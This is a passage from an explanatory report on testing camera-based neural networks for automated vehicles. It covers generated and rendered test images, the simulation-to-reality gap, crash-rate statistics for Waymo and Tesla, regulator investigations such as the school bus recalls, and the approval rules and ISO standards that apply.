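Another requirement is that the network accelerates if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failing images had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was probably right not to accelerate. The generator had not learned the distance precisely enough. The researchers removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data and tried again. This time only one of 1,000 images led to a failure, and that image did not meet the precondition either.

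For the remaining requirement, on following distance, most of the failing images did meet the precondition. These failures are the most likely to be real faults in the driving network, except for any that show a slow queue.

Mozumder and colleagues report that, for every requirement, false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests, including those the network passed. For the green light, false alarms were 11.3% of all tests but, judging by the sample, 100% of the failures. A tester deciding whether to retrain the network needs the share among the failures.

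A requirement can also exclude an answer that is partly right. In another study, Mozumder and colleagues tested three classifiers on generated pictures of animals. If the animal had an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs, the classifier had to choose some kind of insect. The classifiers failed 932 times, and just over a third of the failures were common to all three. The most frequent answers in these shared failures were "cardoon" and "daisy", which were partly right because the insects were sitting on flowers.

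### Searching for errors inside the car

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested five systems that monitor the inside of a car. The systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. They had to answer 12 questions about each picture, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and which way a child seat is facing. Two of the systems were prototypes from BMW.

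The testing tool, ISU-Test, describes a scene by 19 features, including the driver's height, the lighting and the position of any luggage. It renders the scene from 3D models and compares the network's answers with the description. An evolutionary search then keeps the scenes that cause the most errors or differ most from earlier ones, and it changes and recombines their features. The baseline chooses the features at random.

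Errors do not all count equally. Eight of the answers, including those about the seat belt and the child, have a weight of 0.10. The driver's gender and facial expression, a cola bottle and a cola can have a weight of 0.05. A fully correct reply scores 1. The table shows the share of scenes with any error and the share in which the score fell to about 0.8, for example because the model was wrong about both the seat belt and the child:

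| System | Any error, search | Any error, random | Score about 0.8 or less, search | Score about 0.8 or less, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sorokin and Friedl's search helps most where failures are rare. They report a gain of up to ten times over random testing, which is the result for Gemini-2.5-Flash at the lower score (15.2% against 1.5%). If any error counts, the gain for the same model is only about 1.6 times. With MoonDream2, a small open model, there was nothing to gain because it made serious errors in every scene.

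GPT-5-Chat's high rate in the first column is less serious than it looks, because its most frequent mistake was to describe a happy driver as serious, which matters less than overlooking a child. The two prototypes and Gemini-2.5-Flash most often got the direction of the child seat wrong, which matters for safety.

Finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing pictures by visual similarity and counted how many groups each method reached. In the question-answering task, the search and random testing both reached at least 95% of the groups for every system. In a second task, where the models wrote captions for the pictures, the search reached more groups than random testing did. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it reached 86% of the groups, compared with 24% for random testing. However, a caption counted as a failure if it differed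 too much from a reference text, and one failing caption only left out the driver's gender and the seat belt.

### Combinations of blur, brightness and zoom

Testers can also generate images by altering existing ones. A vehicle that brakes hard at dusk may produce images that are both dark and blurred, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that changes that are harmless one at a time can cause errors when combined. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests with one or two changes can predict the results for three or four.

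Each change has a severity from 0 to 5, so three changes have 6³ = 216 combinations. One of these leaves the images unchanged, 15 apply a single change, 75 apply two, and 125 apply all three. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. The result of each test is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

If the changes acted independently, the network's accuracy under a combination of them would be the product of its accuracies under each one. A network that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of the images under three separate changes would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, when all three apply. The accuracy of real networks often differs from this product. Arif and colleagues therefore train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the results of the 91 tests.

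The experiments tested the method on five tasks. For handwritten digits, they combined changes in brightness, zoom and motion blur. A small network called LeNet-5 reads these digits with 98.4% accuracy when the images are unaltered. For street photographs, the experiments shifted and enlarged the picture and changed its contrast. For traffic signs, they used darkening, video transmission errors and blur.

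Arif and colleagues report an error in predicted accuracy of less than 7%, averaged over groups of combinations. More than 90% of the individual predictions were within ten percentage points. The error was largest when all three changes had a severity of at least 3, where predictions were off by up to 10.9 points on average. The method needed 58% fewer runs of the network than testing every combination. Stopping each test once its running result had settled increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% for the four image tasks.

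These results partly support pairwise testing. Tests with two changes give most of the information about how three changes affect accuracy averaged over a thousand or more images. But the method does not predict which images the network will get wrong. If three changes together made a detector miss one pedestrian in a hundred, an estimate with an error of several percentage points would not reveal it. The method is therefore better at finding conditions in which accuracy falls sharply than at checking whether a network meets a 1% error limit.

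### Whether the images are valid

At the highest severities, a person may not be able to read the digit either. A test image is *invalid* if it no longer shows anything the network should recognise, or if its label no longer fits. Invalid images can make up a large part of the apparent failures. Byun and Rayadurgam inspected the 1,000 errors from their digit generator and rejected 337 as invalid.

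Inspecting every image takes too long, so researchers also use automatic measures. A common one is the *kernel inception distance*, or KID. A network trained on photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, and KID measures how much these numbers differ between two sets of images. KID is close to 0 if the sets are alike and rises as they become more different.

Arif and colleagues calculated the KID of altered images for every combination of four changes. For street photographs, images with a KID up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to them. Two combinations with the same total severity had KIDs of 0.044 and 0.088. The first still gave a usable street scene, but the second gave an image that was probably invalid, so total severity is a poor guide to validity.

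The same measure was less reliable for the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. A person could sometimes identify the object in one image but not in another with the same KID, and some images with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one. KID describes sets of images, so it cannot determine whether a single image is usable. Arif and colleagues let experts who know the application choose the limit.

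The result also depends on which images the generated scenes are compared with. Mozumder and colleagues' adapted generator produced driving scenes with a KID between 0.030 and 0.048, while Flux without the add-on scored between 0.113 and 0.312. They compared both with images from the CARLA simulator because it had supplied the training images. A low KID in this test shows that the scenes resemble the simulator's images, but it is weak evidence that they resemble photographs of a real street.

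An image may look natural and still have the wrong label, as in the green-light scenes with a car too close ahead. Automatic measures of realism do not detect this error. Sorokin and Friedl had the same problem when they tried to make their cabin scenes more realistic with recent image editors, including Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1. In preliminary trials, the editors sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side. These images looked more like photographs but no longer matched the descriptions used to label them.

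### Whether failures recur on real images

Even a valid rendered image may cause an error that a photograph of the same scene would not. This is part of the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between a system's behaviour on rendered images and on real ones. The gap can produce false alarms, where the network fails only in simulation, and missed failures, where it fails only in reality.

Suppose the network fails in a share *s* of the simulated scenes. If *a* is the share of these failures that recur in reality, and *b* is the share of simulated successes that turn into real failures, the real failure rate for the same scenes is

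$$p = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

With invented figures of *s* = 5%, *a* = 60% and *b* = 2%, the real rate is 3% + 1.9% = 4.9%. Comparing only the totals of 5% and 4.9% would hide the fact that two in five simulated failures are false alarms and that 39% of real failures do not appear in the simulator. Estimating *a* and *b* requires testing the same scenes both in simulation and in reality.

Sorokin and Friedl made such pairs by re-enacting 53 of their rendered scenes in a real car. They drew the scenes at random from tests that the lighter BMW prototype had passed and failed. Three people took turns as the driver, and a doll stood in for the baby. The re-enactment took up to six hours. Three judges who had not helped to develop the tool compared the pictures and, by majority vote, accepted all 53 pairs as showing the same scene.

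The prototype then answered the 12 questions for both pictures in each pair. Its answers can vary between runs, so the researchers ran it three times on each picture and used the most frequent answer to each question. The answers for the two pictures counted as agreeing if both were right or both were wrong. They agreed in 89% of comparisons, or about 566 of 636.

This figure is weak evidence about failures, because most of the agreement can come from questions that the model gets right both times. A model that answers 94% of the questions correctly on each kind of picture, with unrelated errors on the two, would be right on both in 88.4% of cases and wrong on both in 0.4%. Its agreement would also be about 89%, but only 6% of its errors on rendered pictures would recur on real ones. Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures in simulation largely carry over to real scenes. Supporting this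 conclusion would require the share of wrong answers on rendered pictures that were also wrong on real ones, which corresponds to *a*.

The disagreements are still useful for improving the renderer. Only 2% of the answers differed for features such as the driver's expression, gender and phone. Most of the differences were in scenes with luggage behind the front seats or a dark seat belt across a black shirt. The rendered belt and shirt were so similar in colour that the model could easily miss the belt.

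The researchers also used *style transfer*, which gives one picture the colours and textures of another while keeping its content. This raised the agreement by 2.6%, although the KID between the rendered and real pictures fell only from 0.175 to 0.15. They suggest that objects that are hard to see in reality also became hard to see in the altered pictures. A simulator can show things too clearly, which makes the tests too easy.

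### Painting over the simulator's pictures

One way to reduce the gap between simulated and real images is to keep the simulator's scene but replace its picture with a more realistic one. Attaoui and colleagues do this with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). Training a GAN involves two networks. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, so each has to improve as the other does.

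Their GAN starts from the map in which the colour of each pixel encodes its class, not from the simulator's picture, and turns that map into a realistic street image. They trained it on the Cityscapes photographs, which come from European cities, because their simulator's streets look like American suburbs. The map still labels the new image correctly, provided the GAN draws a car wherever the map has one.

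Sometimes the GAN leaves a car out. To detect this without inspecting every image, Attaoui and colleagues run the network under test on both the simulator's image and the GAN's version. The network was trained on photographs, so it normally does better on the GAN's version. If its score for finding cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than 0.1 lower on the GAN's version than on the simulator's, the tool treats this as a GAN error and discards the image.

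This rule can also discard real failures. Suppose the GAN adds a reflection to a car window, like those seen on real streets, and the network then misses the car. The score falls just as it would if the car were absent, so the tool discards the kind of failure that a more realistic renderer should reveal. A person could recover these cases by checking the discarded images, but this would use up some of the time saved.

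In the street experiments, the search varied only the position and direction of the camera car. It excluded pictures without cars and those in which cars filled at least 40% of the image, since any network would fail on a picture showing only a car door. Attaoui and colleagues report that the network was less accurate on the scenes this search found, and that the scenes were more varied, than with random generation, the same search without the GAN, or two other tools. Retraining the network on these images raised its accuracy by eight percentage points. They conclude that testers should always add a trained GAN to this kind of search.

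### Rebuilding a real street

A renderer can reproduce a real street from a recording instead of inventing one. For *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) recorded a drive along a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and cars parked on the roadway. Their software takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap and finds the parked cars in the sensor data, and a person can correct the cars' positions. The software then fits Gaussian splats to the camera images. These are soft coloured blobs, also used in work on proofs.

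The tests are closed-loop: CARLA calculates how the car moves, and the splats supply the view from each new camera position. To find out how much the pictures matter, Jannussi and colleagues ran the same steering network in a real Volkswagen, in the reconstructed street with splats, and in the reconstructed street with CARLA's own pictures. They held the speed at 20 km/h and repeated each test three times:

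| | Real street | Splat images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |
| KID from the recorded images | not applicable | 0.012 | 0.246 |

With CARLA's pictures, the car left the road twice and crashed into another car once. All three failures were false alarms, since the same network drove the real street without trouble. If the choice of pictures made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three failures among the six simulated runs happened with CARLA's pictures. The experiment is small, but it shows that a simulator can make a network look much worse than it is.

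Mozumder and colleagues' images were within a KID of 0.048 of CARLA's, but CARLA's pictures were about five times as far from photographs of this street, with a KID of 0.246. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments used different images and sample sizes, which affect KID.

Three successful runs are consistent with a high failure rate. A system that fails 63% of the time would still pass three runs in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, the real car never failed, so the experiment could reveal false alarms but could not show whether the splats reproduce a real failure. Testing that would require a street where the real car sometimes fails and a way to let it fail safely.

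With the splats, the car was also outside the driving corridor at 67.3% of the measured points, by an average of 49 centimetres, while on the real street it stayed inside throughout. On a street narrowed by parked cars, half a metre can be enough to cause a scrape. The reconstruction reproduced the outcome of the drive but not its safety margin, so a robustness score based on it would be unreliable.

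This kind of renderer also limits what a tester can change. Jannussi and colleagues have not yet added moving objects, so their method does not reproduce a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A game engine can place a pedestrian anywhere, at any time of day, but its pictures look less like photographs.

### Waymo's generated worlds

Generative models could produce realistic pictures of events that no camera has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced the Waymo World Model, which it called "hyper-realistic" (Waymo, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates virtual environments from text prompts.

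One of Waymo's demonstrations shows its driving software avoiding a vehicle travelling the wrong way. The simulation starts from a recording of a real event and continues with generated data for the cameras and the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The generated data provides the views missing from the recording once the software steers differently from the real car.

A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews, a transport news service, that traditional simulation models are limited by the data companies collect on the road, while the new model can simulate situations the fleet has never observed. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads.

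These are the company's own claims, and "hyper-realistic" is not a measurement. For events that have occurred, Waymo or an outside tester could check how realistic the generated images are by running the same software on recorded and generated images and counting how often its decisions differ, as in the Munich comparison. No recording exists of an event that no car has met, such as a tornado crossing the road, so testers have to assume that a model that is accurate for ordinary traffic is also accurate for tornadoes. That assumption is weakest for the rarest events, where generated images would be most useful, because the model has seen the fewest examples of them.

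Generated images can reveal faults even if some of their details are wrong. If the software fails to slow down for an obstacle that any person would recognise, engineers have a reason to investigate. It is harder to draw conclusions from a success, because the real event might look different in a way that affects the network's output.

### How often the failures occur in use

The failure rates in these experiments do not measure how often the systems fail in use, because the researchers did not choose their scenes to match real frequencies. This applies to random testing as well as directed search. In Sorokin and Friedl's scenes, seat belts are either on or off, so if the random baseline picks each option equally often, half of its drivers are unbelted.

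TestifAI's averages have the same limitation. They give every combination of severities equal weight, and in 125 of the 216 combinations all three changes occur together. The overall average therefore depends mostly on images altered in three ways at once, which may be rare for a given camera. Users can select the combinations they expect, but they need records from real cameras to know which to expect.

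Mozumder and colleagues generated a thousand images for each requirement. Tests on these images estimate only a conditional rate, such as how often the network accelerates when a vehicle is close ahead. That rate also depends on the training images, which came from a single town in the simulator.

If a fleet has never encountered an event, its driving records give only an upper limit on how often the event occurs. For example, if an event has not occurred in 200 million miles, one can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once every 67 million miles in similar traffic. Generating a million pictures of the event shows how the software might respond to it but does not lower that limit.

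## Evidence from vehicles on the road and the tests regulators ask for

The other way to sample realistic images is to drive. A camera on a public road records real scenes in the proportions in which they occur there, and nobody has to describe or render them. At 25 mph and 30 images a second, it records 4,320 images per mile. Driving also tests the whole vehicle, and nobody has to label images to recognise a collision as a failure. But serious collisions are rare, so a vehicle has to drive very far without one before that is much evidence that it is safe.

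### The mileage needed to compare deaths

Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose deaths occur independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda m}$. As with the 299 tests without a miss, this chance should be at most 5% for vehicles that are only as safe as human drivers:

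$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

To show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years, or about 275 million miles, without a death. The required distance rises to 435 million miles if one person dies and 578 million if two do. Even a system twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

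Larger fleets have since made the first of these distances attainable. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, private robotaxi fleets in China and the US had 8,000 vehicles between them in 2025. That many cars could drive 275 million miles in 57 days at the same pace. The assumptions behind the figure are harder to satisfy:

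- Deaths are not independent, because one crash can kill several people. The 2013 deaths occurred in about 30,000 crashes, and counting crashes instead of deaths raises the requirement to about 300 million miles.
- The human rate is an average over all American roads, vehicles and drivers, including drunk ones. On streets where people cause half as many deaths per mile, a fair comparison takes twice the distance.
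- The miles have to resemble those the vehicle will drive in use. A fleet that stays at home in fog learns nothing about fog.
- The formula ignores all other evidence about the vehicle, such as simulations and track tests.

The website Driverless Future said the RAND conclusion was untenable in its original form because of major mistakes in the statistical argument. The arithmetic is correct under its assumptions, but RAND calculated only how much driving would be enough if driving were the only evidence.

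Less severe outcomes can be tested in far fewer miles because they happen more often. In 2013, there were 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the claim that a vehicle injures no more people per mile than human drivers do. Published comparisons therefore mostly use injuries.

### Software updates

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle never changes. Strictly speaking, a retrained network has not driven any miles yet. Suppose a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and gets new software every two months, so each version drives 30 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper limit on that version's death rate is still about 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate, even if the fleet has driven a billion miles in total.

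Most updates leave much of the software unchanged, so discarding all earlier miles would be too strict. Engineers can argue that an update affects only certain situations, rerun the old tests, and treat the earlier miles as partial evidence, for example by using Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian inference. But they need to support the claim that the update's effects are limited, because an update can also change the vehicle's behaviour in situations its developers did not expect.

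### Crash rates published by 2026

By the end of March 2026, Waymo had recorded 220.6 million driverless miles: 80.6 million in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with human drivers in the same areas, in which Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The comparison counts all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

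Waymo says the 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer serious crashes. That means human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance, while the robotaxis had three. With three observed crashes, the upper limit on the expected number is 7.75 at 95% confidence, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even at that limit, the reduction would be about 84%, provided the estimate for human drivers is right.

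There is not yet enough data to compare death rates reliably. At the 2013 national average, a fleet would be expected to have about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, with a 9% chance of having none. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would therefore not have shown with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate was below the average.

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it publishes its methods and data, and Waymo (2025) records changes and links to older versions, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covered the first 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven groups by type. This helps to show whether one type of crash has a high rate despite a low overall crash rate.

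Outsiders can calculate how often Waymo's driverless cars crash per mile, but they cannot do this for other companies' vehicles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, points out that companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage. Waymo discloses its driverless miles voluntarily, and other companies do not.

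The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. People do not report every minor collision to the police, but a robotaxi records its own, so an unadjusted comparison makes the robotaxi look worse. The method Waymo describes uses human crash rates on surface streets, which are the wrong benchmark for freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow. The 220.6 million miles cover many versions of the software, so the average may not describe the latest one.

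The evidence is even more indirect for a camera-based network. Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar and can get advice from remote staff, so their crash rate reflects how well all of these work together. A vehicle could be safe even if its camera network often misses pedestrians, as long as the lidar detects them.

Tesla's driver assistance system, called Full Self-Driving or FSD, relies only on cameras, but a human driver has to supervise it. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's own figures for a year of driving in North America, which nobody has audited independently:

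| Driving mode | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD in use | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with its active safety features on | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises FSD as nine times safer than a human, which is the ratio of the first figure to the third. The ratio falls to three when FSD is compared with people driving Teslas by hand. This lower ratio still does not isolate the network's contribution, because people may use FSD on easier roads, and their interventions prevent some collisions. In November 2026, Tesla announced that a new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but it did not define such cases or name the baseline.

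Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that whether a vehicle is acceptable also depends on risks that a net failure rate does not capture, including negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Few people would accept a fleet that halved total deaths but killed more children outside schools.

### Stopped school buses

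American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo had to submit an account of this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains that account.

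Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This rule had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then treated themselves as obstructing it and moved on to clear the road.

The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the extended arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, the police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

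By this account, both planning and the prediction it depended on failed. The cars had responded to the bus before they moved on. The scene was foreseeable, since school buses stop on every school day. The fault had not appeared in millions of earlier miles because the update introduced it.

To reveal this fault, the scenario has to continue until the bus folds its arm back, and it has to require that the car, once stopped, stays still until then. A catalogue of school bus pictures would have missed the fault, as would a scenario that ended when the car stopped. Testers should also vary how long the bus waits and where the car stands, since these could affect whether the software treats the car as being in the way. They have to rerun the scenario after every update, including updates unrelated to buses.

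Waymo's correction did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

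In this case the car did need to request help, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Testing the network alone, or the car without its remote assistants, could not have reproduced this error. The catalogue therefore needs scenarios in which the assistant answers wrongly or late, and a requirement for what the car does when the answer contradicts what its cameras show.

People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, so matching the average driver would be a poor requirement for this scene. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo answered that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

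### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla concerns how FSD handles poor camera images. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. The agency found further crashes of this kind through Tesla's answers, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

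Tesla began to develop an improved warning function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA suspects that the count is too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all such crashes consistently.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is often the last step before a recall. The agency has not yet established a defect.

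On the evidence so far, the perception system first failed to detect the road user and then failed to recognise that the image was poor. The scenes were foreseeable; NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation".

The letter is also a useful guide to what a scenario catalogue should contain. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. It wants answers for different severities, such as different densities of fog. It also asks how long after something first obscures the view the system detects the problem, and how long it takes for the driver to get a warning.

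A tester can turn the last of these into a requirement. At 60 mph, a car covers about 27 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 92 metres to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A scenario catalogue that varies only fog density could miss a late warning, because the scenario must also include the car entering the fog.

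NHTSA also asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Without those figures, the agency can count crashes in poor visibility but cannot compare their rate with the crash rate in other driving.

### Road works and flood water

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into road works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane and into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

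The report describes a failure to recognise the closures in Phoenix, but leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault in the Bay Area. Road works are an obvious entry for any scenario catalogue, and the Phoenix ones were planned, so their place and time were available before the cars arrived. The Bay Area cases suggest that testers also need scenes in which avoiding a different hazard would lead the car through the cones.

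The dates also matter for the mileage calculation, because five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven on another. All cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one is likely to cause the same error in others. If failures cluster, the formula for independent events makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Another recall concerned a scene that the car had interpreted correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but drove on. The network would have passed a test that only checked whether it detected water.

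Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. Removing a scene from the domain is quicker than teaching the car to handle it, but it works only if the operator can predict where flooding will occur.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

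None of these cases required a broken part. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). A typical example is a network that misses a lorry in low sun. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a *triggering condition*.

Like Rueß and Burton, ISO 21448 separates known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones:

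| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stopped school bus for which the car waits | A flooded fast road, once Waymo had seen its car drive on |
| Unknown | A carnival that the car would pass safely, though nobody has tried it | A stopped school bus, from the August 2025 update until engineers noticed the fault |

Developers can make a known hazardous scenario safe by improving the system, or keep the vehicle away from it. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they can analyse the system's weaknesses, search in simulation and drive on real roads. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which again raises the question of how much driving is enough.

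The school bus case shows that the table describes only one version of the software. The scene had long been familiar, but a software update made it hazardous, and for several weeks nobody at Waymo knew why. A catalogue that lists every important scene can still contain unknown hazards if its test results come from an older version.

### What approval rules and standards accept

Official rules for automated vehicles mostly apply to the whole vehicle or its driving system. They require several kinds of evidence because no simulator, test track or record of miles driven is sufficient by itself.

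EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that serve a fixed area. The manufacturer must show how the vehicle handles a set of traffic scenarios, and authorities check the safety concept, the company's safety management and the results of physical tests. Simulations count only if the manufacturer demonstrates that its simulation tools are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the vehicles perform in use.

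The regulation also suggests an indicative risk limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence, by driving alone, that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 mph. At that speed, the 2013 US death rate corresponds to about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, so the European limit is stricter than the American average.

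On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the requirements for manufacturers. They must have an audited safety management system and test environments, including virtual ones, that meet strict credibility criteria. They must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicles must store safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting performance after release.

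Checking whether a simulator is credible enough to test a camera-based network has to include checking its images. CARLA's images caused the false alarms in the Munich experiment, and comparing the simulated vehicle's braking and steering with the real one's would not have revealed this.

Under the UN rules, the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a higher standard than average driving, but testers need to specify what a competent driver would do. In January 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. The car may have met the standard if a competent driver only has to brake quickly once the child appears, but it could have failed if such a driver would already have slowed down because of the school, the parked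 cars and the other children.

The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in any of them that applies the rules. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements. The better-sourced date for the UN rules to take effect is January 2027, which the secretary of the responsible working party gave to AFP. WAM expected them to take effect about a month after the vote.

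The technical standards differ in how directly they deal with the network:

| Document | What it addresses | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The automated vehicle and its driving system | Scenarios, audits, physical tests, credible simulation, reports from use |
| UN rules of June 2026 | The driving system as part of the vehicle | Similar evidence, with stored data and continuous monitoring |
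| ISO 21448 | The vehicle's function, including limits of its sensors and algorithms | Analysis of triggering conditions, tests of known scenarios, a search for unknown ones |
| ISO 34502 | The driving system on motorways | Scenarios that disturb perception, judgement of traffic or vehicle control |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in the vehicle, including camera-based networks | Safety requirements for the component, suitable data, tests, and an argument that links them |

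ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the closest of these to a standard for the network. It covers how developers derive the network's requirements from the vehicle's, and how they choose and check the training and test data. It does not set a detection rate that every network must reach. SAE International, an engineering association, issued SAE J3321 in March 2026 as an information report with no mandatory requirements.

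The UN rules do not apply to driver assistance systems. They therefore do not cover Tesla's FSD as long as a driver has to supervise it, even though FSD relies more heavily on camera-based networks than Waymo's robotaxis do.
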